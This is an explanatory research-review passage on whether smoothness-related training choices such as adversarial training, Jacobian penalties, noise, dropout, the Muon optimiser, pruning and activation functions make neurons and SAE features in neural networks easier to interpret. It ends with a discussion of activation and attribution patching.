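The largest human study found little benefit from robust training. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine vision models, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of 84 neurons or channels per model, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

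People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were natural images, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. When the examples were feature visualisations, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than the ordinary one, and better than every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Natural images were still much more helpful than feature visualisations.

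This pattern suggests that robust training improved the visualisations more than the neurons. If the neurons had become much more selective, people should also have found them easier to understand from natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues could have missed a small improvement, though, because they chose the number of neurons to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

They also checked whether neurons that are inactive more often are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This is another reason not to treat sparser activations in a smooth network as evidence that its neurons are clearer.

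The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the neurons. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, accuracy dropped sharply for both models they tried. People can also get the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which show almost nothing about what activates the neuron. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 53.6% for a vision transformer.

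Correcting for this reversed the order of those two models. The ResNet had scored 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the ResNet was only 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer was about 26 points above its own. Nobody seems to have measured a baseline for the robust ResNet-50. If that baseline differs from the ordinary network's by several points, the natural-image comparison could hide a real improvement or decline.

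Colin and colleagues developed a better test, which uses SAE latents instead of neurons. In one task, participants study examples of what activates a latent, then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. In another, they describe the latent in words. Supervised and foundation models of similar size differed clearly. On the clicking task, a supervised transformer scored 86 and DINOv2 scored 71, where 50 is chance. Latents with more localised activity were easier to understand, but models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to have clearer latents.

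None of their six models was adversarially trained or 1-Lipschitz. Recent SAE work on robust classifiers, by Gorton and Lewis and in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured reconstruction error and effective features but didn't ask people to interpret the latents. There seem to be no published SAE or neuron-level tests of 1-Lipschitz vision networks. To find out whether the improvement in saliency maps extends to internal features, researchers could run Colin and colleagues' test on the robust and ordinary ResNet-50, and on 1-Lipschitz networks trained with and without the transport loss.

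## How Jacobian penalties, noise and dropout change neuron sparsity

Adversarial training mainly lowers a network's sensitivity to the worst small change in its input. Penalising the Jacobian or adding random noise during training can lower its sensitivity summed over all input directions. The choice matters for sparsity because this sum grows with the number of active neurons, while limiting sensitivity in the worst direction can leave every neuron active.

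### Frobenius and spectral penalties

Take a layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, and let $w_j$ now stand for the incoming weights of neuron $j$. At a given input, the Jacobian has the row $w_j$ for each active neuron and a row of zeros for each inactive one. Its squared *Frobenius norm*, the sum of its squared entries, is therefore

$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\|w_j\|^2.$$

Every active neuron adds to this sum. The spectral norm depends only on the direction that the layer stretches most, so a neuron that responds to another direction may add nothing to it.

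| Active neurons | Squared Frobenius norm | Squared spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| One, with weights of length 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten perpendicular, each of length 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten identical, each of length 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten identical, each of length 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

For the layer in the second row, switching off some of the neurons wouldn't reduce a spectral penalty, but switching off nine of them would cut a Frobenius penalty by 90%. The ten neurons in the last row have the same Frobenius penalty as the single neuron in the first row, and together they compute the same function as that neuron if the next layer also gives each of them a weight of 0.32. The Frobenius penalty therefore favours fewer active neurons only when the neurons' weights can't shrink to compensate.

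A Frobenius penalty can also favour features that line up with neurons. Suppose two features are never active together and each neuron has a ReLU. With one feature on each neuron, each input activates one neuron, and the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 1. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of polysemanticity without superposition, one feature activates both neurons and the other activates only one, so the average rises to 1.5. The Jacobian's spectral norm is 1 in every case. The ReLUs create this preference, since rotation doesn't change the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix.

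### Why the gradient misses neurons switching off

Gradient descent on the ReLU penalty doesn't directly optimize for this advantage. On one input, neuron $j$ contributes $\|w_j\|^2$ if it is active and 0 if it isn't. Lowering the bias of an active neuron doesn't change the penalty until the neuron reaches its threshold and turns off, when its contribution drops to 0. The gradient with respect to the bias is therefore zero on both sides of the threshold. The gradient with respect to the weights is $2w_j$ for an active neuron, so the penalty acts like weight decay applied only to active neurons.

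Shrinking the weights can still produce sparsity as a side effect. If a neuron's weights contribute 0.5 to its input and its bias is −0.3, halving the weights switches it off. But a neuron with a positive bias stays on however much its weights shrink, and it may become active on more inputs.

With a smooth activation function $\varphi$, the neuron's contribution to the penalty becomes $\varphi'(z_j)^2\|w_j\|^2$, where $z_j$ is its input after adding the bias. This changes gradually with $z_j$, so the gradient can push the neuron towards a flatter part of the function. Whether that turns the neuron off depends on the function's shape. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has a squared slope of 0.78 at $z=2$, 0.25 at 0 and 0.01 at −2, so the penalty pushes the neuron's output towards 0. A sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, is flat at both ends, so the penalty can push the output towards 1 as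 easily as towards 0.

### Contractive autoencoders

*Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Jacobian penalty for autoencoders with sigmoid units. Their *contractive autoencoder* minimises reconstruction error plus $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input. The encoder and decoder share weights, which prevents the network from shrinking activations in the encoder and enlarging them again in the decoder.

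The table gives their results on handwritten digits for networks with 1,000 hidden units. A unit counts as saturated if its activation is below 0.05 or above 0.95. The test error is for classifiers initialized with the learned weights.

| Training | Average Frobenius norm (× 10⁻⁴) | Saturated units | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive penalty | 0.73 | 86.4% | 1.14% |
| Gaussian noise on the input | 0.86 | 17.8% | 1.18% |
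| Weight decay | 5.00 | 13.0% | 1.68% |
| Plain autoencoder | 17.5 | 49.9% | 1.78% |

The 86.4% figure counts units near 1 as well as units near 0, so it doesn't measure sparsity. A layer with most of its units fully on could have the same score. Rifai and colleagues point out that sparse sigmoid layers tend to have small Jacobians, because a unit near 0 is on a flat part of the curve. But a layer with a small Jacobian isn't necessarily sparse, or even saturated. Training with Gaussian noise gave nearly as small a Jacobian with only 17.8% of units saturated.

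The penalty changed which directions the hidden layer responded to. On small greyscale photographs, the contractive autoencoder's Jacobian had fewer large singular values than those of the other autoencoders, meaning that its hidden layer responded strongly to fewer input directions. Rifai and colleagues attribute this to the penalty suppressing the response to every direction while the reconstruction error preserves the response to directions in which the data vary. This may make the layer simpler to describe, but it doesn't show that single units have clearer meanings.

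### How input noise becomes a Jacobian penalty

Noise on the input has a similar effect because a steep function amplifies it. Add independent Gaussian noise ε with variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry of the input, and train the network $f$ to produce the target $y$ anyway. For small noise, $f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+J\varepsilon$, and the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-y\|^2\approx\|f(x)-y\|^2+\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

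The Frobenius norm appears because the noise is equally strong in every direction. A more exact expansion adds a term equal to the network's curvature times its remaining error. Rifai and colleagues note that this term shrinks as the network fits the data better.

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the output, so noise discourages sensitivity in the hidden layer only where that sensitivity affects the output. This is one reason Rifai and colleagues penalised the hidden layer directly.

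### Sparse activations from noise

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training with noise made ReLU networks sparse, while training with the Jacobian penalty alone did not. In their main experiments, they trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 data from noisy copies. Up to a point, stronger noise led to fewer active neurons on each input.

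The missing gradient probably explains much of the difference. Noise makes a neuron's input $z$ vary with a standard deviation of $s=\sigma\|w\|$, so a neuron near its threshold is active on some noisy copies of an image and inactive on others. As its bias is lowered, the fraction of copies on which it is active falls gradually, and the loss changes gradually too. The table follows from Bricken and colleagues' formulas for how far noise moves a ReLU neuron's activation from its noise-free value.

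| Neuron's input without noise | Average shift in activation | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|
| $-2s$ (off) | $0.008s$ | $0.006s^2$ |
| $0$ (at the threshold) | $0.40s$ | $0.50s^2$ |
| $2s$ (on) | $0.008s$ | $0.96s^2$ |

An inactive neuron passes on almost no noise, so a neuron should be off unless it helps with the reconstruction. When it is on, it should be well above the threshold, because near zero the ReLU cuts off only the downward noise, which raises the average output. Bricken and colleagues also derive a pressure for neurons to specialise by having different incoming weights. If two active neurons have similar incoming weights, the same noise moves both, and their errors add up in the output.

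The trained networks largely matched this account. Their biases became negative, and many neurons in the autoencoders trained on pixels learned to detect edges or small spots. ReLU and two similar functions that are flat only on the negative side generally produced sparse activations, while sigmoid and tanh, which are flat at both ends, did not.

The effect also appeared in a three-block version of GPT-2 when Bricken and colleagues added noise before each MLP layer. With a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The sparsity remained after they removed the noise, no neurons died, and performance didn't drop significantly.

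Other networks did worse. AlexNet, an image classifier, fell from 82% to about 62% accuracy on held-out images, and its apparent sparsity came from dead neurons. In some experiments with noise only in deeper layers, training made the weights before the noise very large, so the noise was small relative to the activations. Internal noise can therefore raise the gain of the layers before it, which is the opposite of what a smoothness constraint is meant to do.

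Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might also reduce polysemanticity, but they measured how many neurons were active, not how many features each one responded to. The edge detectors in the image autoencoders are encouraging, but there is no comparable evidence about what the language model's remaining active neurons represent.

### Shared neurons despite spare room

Pressure for sparsity can itself produce polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary account of the work by Lecomte and colleagues, demonstrates this in an autoencoder with $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and only the output has a ReLU. Each input contains one feature at strength 1. If $v_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$, and $v_i$ is the list of these weights for feature $i$, the loss is

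$$\sum_i\Bigl[(1-\|v_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k|v_{ik}|\Bigr].$$

The three terms favour representing each feature at full strength, avoiding positive overlap between features, and keeping total activity low. Leaving out the overlap term and constant factors, training changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

$$(1-\|v_i\|^2)\,|v_{ik}|-\lambda.$$

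Each weight grows in proportion to its size, but the shrinkage is the same for all weights. With $\|v_i\|^2=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.01$, a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.1 shrinks. As $\|v_i\|^2$ approaches 1, the threshold above which weights grow rises until the feature has a nonzero weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest before training.

Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposed pair like those in the toy model. Sharing the neuron then causes no error because the two features are never active together, and nothing in training separates them.

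With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about $n^2/4m$. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Getting the expected number below 1 would take more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature.

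The sparsity pressure in this model comes from a penalty on activity, not on sensitivity. Shi and colleagues report that a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), found that noise can preserve the same accidental sharing of neurons. The kind of noise should matter, because Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction of this model's hidden layer has the same distribution after any rotation, so it doesn't push features to align with single neurons.

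It's uncertain how far the mechanism applies to ordinary networks. Two features can share a neuron by opposite signs only if its activation can be negative, which isn't possible for hidden ReLU neurons like those in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder. Two features could still share such a neuron if the context showed which one was present. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* also predicted that the effect would largely disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that unrelated features rarely do, but that the frequency was worth testing.

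A spectral constraint might work better than a Frobenius one. Capping the weight matrix's spectral norm at 1 would force an opposed pair of full-strength features to separate or shrink. The squared Frobenius norm is $n$ whether or not features share neurons, so limiting it wouldn't discourage sharing.

### Dropout

*Dropout* is another kind of noise. At each training step, it sets a random fraction $D$ of a layer's neurons to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. This makes it risky to store a feature on one neuron. If $D$ is ½ and a single neuron carries a feature of strength 1, the next layer receives either 0 or 2, a typical error of 1. If ten neurons carry equal parts of the feature, the typical error is 0.32. The gain is 1 in both cases, so dropout's pressure to spread features out is separate from any pressure toward smoothness.

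Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout encourages polysemantic neurons. If a code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction $D$ of the information that reaches it, so $N$ layers reduce a capacity of $C$ to $C(1-D)^N$. A redundant code can correct the losses at each layer and keep about $C(1-D)$. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps 11% of its capacity, while the redundant code keeps about 80%. But a redundant code uses several neurons for each feature, and in a layer of fixed width those neurons will often have to represent other features too.

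*Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained small networks on three tasks at once, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. It calculated the number of effective features from how activity was spread over a sparse autoencoder's latents. As dropout rose from 0 to 90%, this number fell by up to 50%, and it fell more in narrow networks than in wide ones.

Both can hold, because each neuron can carry more features while the layer as a whole carries fewer. Suppose a layer of 12 neurons has 12 features without dropout, one on each neuron. With dropout, it might keep only 6 features and spread each over 4 neurons, so that each neuron carries two features on average. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes this explanation, and the larger losses in narrow networks support it, since redundancy uses up a larger share of a small layer.

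This explanation remains a hypothesis because neither paper counted the features on each neuron. Accuracy fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the network got worse at its tasks. Smaller activations could also have lowered the feature count through the SAE's sparsity penalty.

Marshall and Kirchner's experiments also leave open whether dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. They trained image autoencoders with dropout rates of up to 80% and found that higher rates generally concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions. Random projections of the activations also tended to change more smoothly in response to a moving dot at higher rates. Marshall and Kirchner interpret the concentrated variance as a sign of redundancy, but a layer that represented fewer features could also produce it, which would fit the drop in effective features. The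 claim that dropout increases polysemanticity therefore rests mainly on the theory.

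## How optimisers and other training choices change learned features

The most direct test of whether smoothness helps interpretability would be to train two otherwise identical networks, limit the internal Lipschitz constants of one, and compare their features. No published study seems to have made this comparison using SAEs or single-neuron measures, whether the limit came from spectral normalization or another method. The nearest evidence comes from studies that changed the optimiser, the activation function or the weights for other reasons. These changes can alter features a great deal, but the studies rarely measured gain, so they don't show how much of the effect is due to smoothness.

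### Muon spreads activity over more directions

Switching to Muon is the closest of these changes to a smoothness constraint, because Muon with weight decay caps each matrix's spectral norm. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers trained with Muon, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and language models trained with Muon and Adam. The optimisers had the same data and training budget, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each.

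The Muon models had the best average performance on corrupted inputs, such as noisy or blurred images and text with typos. But SGD did slightly better than Muon on blurred images with a ResNet-18. Image features learned with Muon also transferred to four new classification tasks at least as well as those learned with the other optimisers.

Ruan and colleagues measured the *effective rank* of each layer's activations to see what had changed inside the networks. Effective rank uses the same entropy formula as the count of effective features, but on the squared singular values of the activations instead of the activity of SAE latents. If the activations have equal strength in ten directions, the effective rank is 10.

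| Network | Optimiser | Effective rank, average over layers | Squared activation in the top ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Adam | 11.1 | 86.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Muon | 16.0 | 82.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Adam | 1.9 | 96.4% |
| Small vision transformer | SGD | 3.4 | 92.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Muon | 6.9 | 89.0% |

They prove a similar result for simplified versions of the optimisers and a linear classifier. In their model, classes come in groups, as dog breeds do, and each input has one component shared by its group and one specific to its class. If both components have strength 1 and each group has $n$ classes, the trained classifier separates groups more strongly than it separates the classes within a group, by a factor of $\sqrt{n+1}$ with Muon and $n+1$ with Adam. With ten groups of ten classes, these factors are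 3.3 and 11, and the effective rank is about 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a possible 99.

A higher effective rank doesn't mean the features are cleaner, because rotating a layer so that every neuron mixes every feature leaves the effective rank unchanged. A large average activation can also make the effective rank low, because the formula doesn't subtract the average. If one component common to all inputs accounts for 90% of the squared activation and 100 other directions share the rest equally, the effective rank is 2.2. The vision transformer trained with Adam, which has an effective rank of 1.9, may have a large component of this kind.

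Ruan and colleagues also trained a simple readout on each layer and measured its margin, which is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. In the vision transformer's last layer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. A larger margin makes a prediction more robust only if the gain doesn't grow with it, and the paper doesn't report the gain. These results establish that the Muon networks coped better with common kinds of corruption, but not that they were smoother.

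### Learning features together or one at a time

Muon learns weak features sooner than SGD does, which is not always an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the order in which the two optimisers learn features. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the strongest feature first and takes time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a feature of strength $s$. A simplified Muon grows all the features at the same rate and finishes each in time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If one feature is 100 times as strong as another, gradient descent takes about 100 times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while the simplified Muon learns the weak one in a tenth of the time it needs for the strong one.

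Gradient descent tends to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. To find out how this affects *spurious* features, which predict the answer in training but not elsewhere, Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the label. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon because it relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD relied on the pixel and Muon was more accurate.

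Learning everything at once can also produce several features where one would be enough. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. SGD found a shared representation with about four dimensions, one for each number, and handled the unseen combinations. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well, but its solution had a much higher effective rank and failed on the unseen ones. Ruan and colleagues interpret a high effective rank as a sign of rich features, while Dragutinović and colleagues see it here as a sign of memorisation. Both can be right, because the measure doesn't distinguish useful directions from redundant ones.

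A small transformer showed a similar difference when it learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. The SGD version relied mostly on one attention head and could also count with a step size it hadn't seen, while the Muon version used both heads more equally and couldn't. These experiments are small and mostly compare Muon with SGD, which is rarely practical for large language models, so they provide less evidence about the effects of switching from Adam to Muon.

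More even feature strengths make weak features easier for an interpreter to find. An SAE with a sparsity penalty of 1 misses any feature whose strength is below 0.5. If two features have strengths of 4 and 0.4, the SAE finds only the first, but if training evens them out to 2 and 1, the SAE finds both. This might help most with features that are weak because they are rare, which may include features for behaviours that an interpreter particularly wants to catch.

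The drawback of evening out the variances is that a few features then account for less of the total variance, as in the earlier example of four features under a hard cap. An SAE with few active latents could therefore have a higher error on a Muon network even if every feature were easier to identify. Some of the extra features may also be spurious or duplicate one another, as in the pixel and translation experiments.

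Ruan and colleagues' GPT-2 models would be good for testing which effect is larger, because the Adam and Muon versions have the same architecture, data and training budget. The paper's main results include no SAEs or measures of single neurons.

### Whether the optimiser favours neurons

Muon might also affect whether features line up with neurons. Rotating a layer's activations rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon, like a spectral cap, treats all sets of axes alike. Adam's update depends on the axes because it scales each weight's update separately. In a simplified version of Adam that changes every weight by η per step, building a feature of length 1 on a single neuron takes $1/\eta$ steps. Spreading the feature over 100 neurons, with a weight of 0.1 each, takes a tenth as many. Adam may therefore encourage features to mix neurons, and switching to Muon would remove that pressure.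 The network's nonlinearities could still align features with neurons or spread them across neurons, and nobody seems to have tested the net effect.

*Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (Park, 2022), an undergraduate project that predates Muon, found large differences between optimisers in small networks of sigmoid units trained to classify handwritten digits. A neuron's *selectivity* is $(u-v)/(u+v)$, where $u$ is its average activation on the digit that activates it most and $v$ is its average on the other nine. Adagrad and Adadelta are older optimisers that, like Adam, adjust the step size for each weight. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer.

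| Optimiser | Accuracy | Sparsity (0 to 1) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 97.7% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Adam | 98.1% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Adadelta | 98.2% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Adagrad | 98.1% | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Networks trained with Adagrad had activations nearly twice as sparse as those trained with Adam at the same accuracy, so the optimiser can affect sparsity without affecting performance. But selectivity is a weak test of monosemanticity, because a neuron that averages 0.9 on two digits and 0.1 on the other eight has a selectivity of 0.65, the same as the Adagrad average.

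Park also found that weight decay lowered sparsity and selectivity. Accuracy fell too, and Park suspected that this drop caused the other two. The result therefore doesn't show that shrinking weights makes neurons less selective in a network that still works well.

### What pruning does to SAE features

Pruning a trained network might seem to simplify it, but it doesn't necessarily make the network smoother. For example, the matrix

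$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

has a spectral norm of 1.43, and deleting its smallest entry, the −0.9, raises the norm to 1.62.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights from three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, without retraining them. They trained new SAEs on the pruned models and compared the decoder directions with those from the original models. Wanda, a pruning method that selects weights based on both their size and how active their inputs are, damaged the features less than simply removing the smallest weights.

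Pruning with Wanda lowered SAE error in Gemma 3 1B but raised it slightly in Llama 3.2 1B. When Wanda removed 60% of Gemma's weights, the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain fell from 36.7% to 24.1%, but the model no longer worked. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely continuations that would leave it just as uncertain, rose from 64 to 110,751. Llama remained usable after Wanda removed 30% of its weights, with perplexity rising only from 17.7 to 20.9 and unexplained variance from 35.6% to 37.3%. Gemma's lower error could be mistaken for simplification, so comparisons of SAE error need models with similar losses.

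Borobia and colleagues were most struck that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents still had a close match in the pruned model's SAE, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that rare features depend on more specific sets of weights, which pruning is less likely to disrupt.

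A shared random seed may be a simpler explanation for the overlap. SAEs trained on the original and pruned models often shared more than half of their latents, but the comparison appears to have used the same SAE seed for both. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4%. A latent that is rarely active receives few updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs, whether or not the model's feature survived pruning. Comparing the models with different SAE seeds would help settle this.

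The latents that survived pruning were also no more important to the model than those that did not. Removing one of the best-matched latents changed the model's predictions about as much as removing one of the worst-matched, with a difference of at most 1.2%. Results from pruning a finished model are therefore weak evidence about smoothness. They are also weak evidence about networks trained with sparse weights from the start, because those networks can reorganise their features as they learn.

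### Monosemantic solutions at the same loss

Some training choices can make individual neurons more specific to one feature without making the network perform worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response to single features came from one feature.

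Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. The final networks seemed to be separate local minima, because the number of monosemantic neurons stopped changing once the loss levelled off.

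The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active, but a small weight decay on the biases gradually raised them until learning began. This produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. Loss did not increase when there were more neurons than features, but it was slightly higher with 256 to 512 neurons. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together performed a rough linear reconstruction of the input.

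A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive on most inputs, which lowers the average local gain. But it also weakens the neuron's response to its own feature, so the outgoing weights need to be larger to restore the signal, as in the slope argument. A penalty on average gain might therefore favour solutions with negative biases, while a strict cap on gain might rule them out. Jermyn and colleagues didn't measure gain and applied weight decay only to the biases, so their results don't show how limits on weight size affect monosemanticity.

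Their result also shows that equal loss doesn't imply equally clean features. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), by contrast, Adam reached a loss nearly 50% lower than SGD's at one learning rate, but the features were about equally useful to a simple classifier. Matching losses is still a sensible control, but a study of smoothness would also need to try several learning rates and starting biases. Otherwise, researchers might mistake an effect of the local minimum that training happened to reach for an effect of the smoothness constraint.

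It is unclear whether realistic models can be made monosemantic with as little loss of performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the question as unsettled, citing one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity correlated positively with model capacity.

### Smooth activation functions and neuron specialisation

The choice of activation function also affects how many neurons are monosemantic. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs grouped into 25 or 50 clusters. The correct output depended on a different input direction in each cluster, so a network had to recognise the cluster and apply its rule. Many neurons *specialised*, meaning their weights lined up with the directions relevant to one cluster. A specialised neuron counted as monosemantic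 if more than half of its total squared activation came from inputs in that cluster.

The study compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. It also compared ReGLU and SwiGLU, which apply ReLU and a smooth curve, respectively, to one linear function of the input and multiply the result by another. The table gives the percentage of specialised neurons that were monosemantic.

| Activation function | 25 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
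|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 65.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GELU | 45.7 | 65.4 | 79.8 |
| ReGLU | 95.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| SwiGLU | 71.8 | 68.9 | 56.7 |

In all three tests, the version with a sharp corner had a higher percentage than its smooth counterpart, probably because ReLU outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, while GELU can output values down to about −0.17. If a GELU neuron's typical activation is 1 on its own cluster and −0.17 on each of 49 others, only 41% of its squared activation comes from its own cluster, so it would fail the test even though it responds strongly to one cluster.

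The result also depends on whether one compares shares of active neurons or total counts. In the first test, 78% of the active GELU neurons specialised, compared with 16% of the active ReLU neurons. About 36% of active GELU neurons were therefore both specialised and monosemantic, compared with 10% for ReLU. The ReLU network still had more such neurons in total, roughly 400 compared with 150, because far more of its neurons were active.

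"Smooth" here means having no sharp corner, which is a matter of curvature rather than slope. GELU is smooth in this sense, but its slope reaches about 1.13, so its Lipschitz constant is slightly higher than ReLU's. ReGLU, which produced the cleanest neurons overall, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies two functions that both grow with the input. So neither a small Lipschitz constant nor low curvature was necessary for monosemantic neurons in this task.

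### How softmax linear units hid features

Cleaner neurons can come at the expense of features that become harder to see. In 2022, a few months before they published the toy model of superposition, Elhage and colleagues designed the *softmax linear unit* (SoLU) to make neurons in language models more monosemantic. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's softmax weight:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

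Large inputs suppress smaller ones, so a feature keeps most of its strength only if it is concentrated on a few neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that puts an input of 3 on one neuron gives an output of 2.22. A feature of the same length spread over four neurons, with an input of 1.5 on each, gives an output of only 0.31 on each, for a total length of 0.61.

In blind tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. But SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so Elhage and colleagues added layer normalization after it to recover the performance. In the example, the normalization restores the second feature to the same overall length as the first when each occurs alone. They concluded that SoLU might make some features clearer while hiding others in small activations spread over many neurons. Someone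 who looks only at what activates each neuron most strongly would miss the hidden features.

A limit on gain might block this route, because amplifying small activations takes a steep response. Newhouse and colleagues' Lipschitz transformers, for instance, have no layer normalization. But the hidden features were presumably useful, since performance recovered when layer normalization amplified them. If a smoothness constraint removed them, the remaining neurons might give a more complete picture of a less capable network.

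## Whether smoother networks have circuits that are easier to find and check

A network can have neurons that are easy to interpret and still have circuits that nobody can follow, because a circuit also depends on how its parts connect. Low curvature makes it easier to estimate which parts matter, and small gain limits how much an error in explaining one layer can affect the output. But neither reduces the number of connections an interpreter has to trace.

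### Activation patching and its shortcut

To find a circuit, researchers usually compare two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two names comes first. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from the other prompt, and record the change in a score, such as the right name's lead over the wrong one. A large change means the component matters for the behaviour.

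Each component needs its own run, so the compute required adds up quickly. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks, so testing each one on 200 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) introduced a much faster approximation. Let $F(a)$ be the score as a function of a component's activation $a$, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the patch makes to $a$. The true effect is $F(a+\Delta)-F(a)$. *Attribution patching* estimates it as

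$$\nabla F(a)\cdot\Delta,$$

which is the effect the patch would have if the slope stayed the same all the way. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once.

### Why low curvature helps more than small gain

The error in the estimate comes from changes in the slope along the patch:

$$F(a+\Delta)-F(a)-\nabla F(a)\cdot\Delta=\int_0^1\bigl[\nabla F(a+t\Delta)-\nabla F(a)\bigr]\cdot\Delta\;dt.$$

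Suppose the gradient is itself Lipschitz, with constant $M$. A fraction $t$ of the way along the patch, it has changed by at most $Mt\|\Delta\|$. The integrand is then at most $Mt\|\Delta\|^2$, so

$$|\text{error}|\le\frac M2\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Now suppose we know only that $F$ has Lipschitz constant $K$. The true effect and the estimate can each be as large as $K\|\Delta\|$, and they can have opposite signs, so all we can conclude is that

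$$|\text{error}|\le 2K\|\Delta\|.$$

This is twice the largest effect the patch could have, so the bound can't even establish whether the effect is positive or negative.

Attribution patching is exact for $100x$ because the function is linear, even though it is steep. For $0.01\sin(100x)$, which is less steep but curved, a patch from 0 to 0.0314 has an estimated effect of 0.0314. The true effect is about zero because the curve rises and comes back down over that interval.

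For ranking components, curvature matters only relative to slope, because dividing the network's output by 10 divides every effect and every error by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

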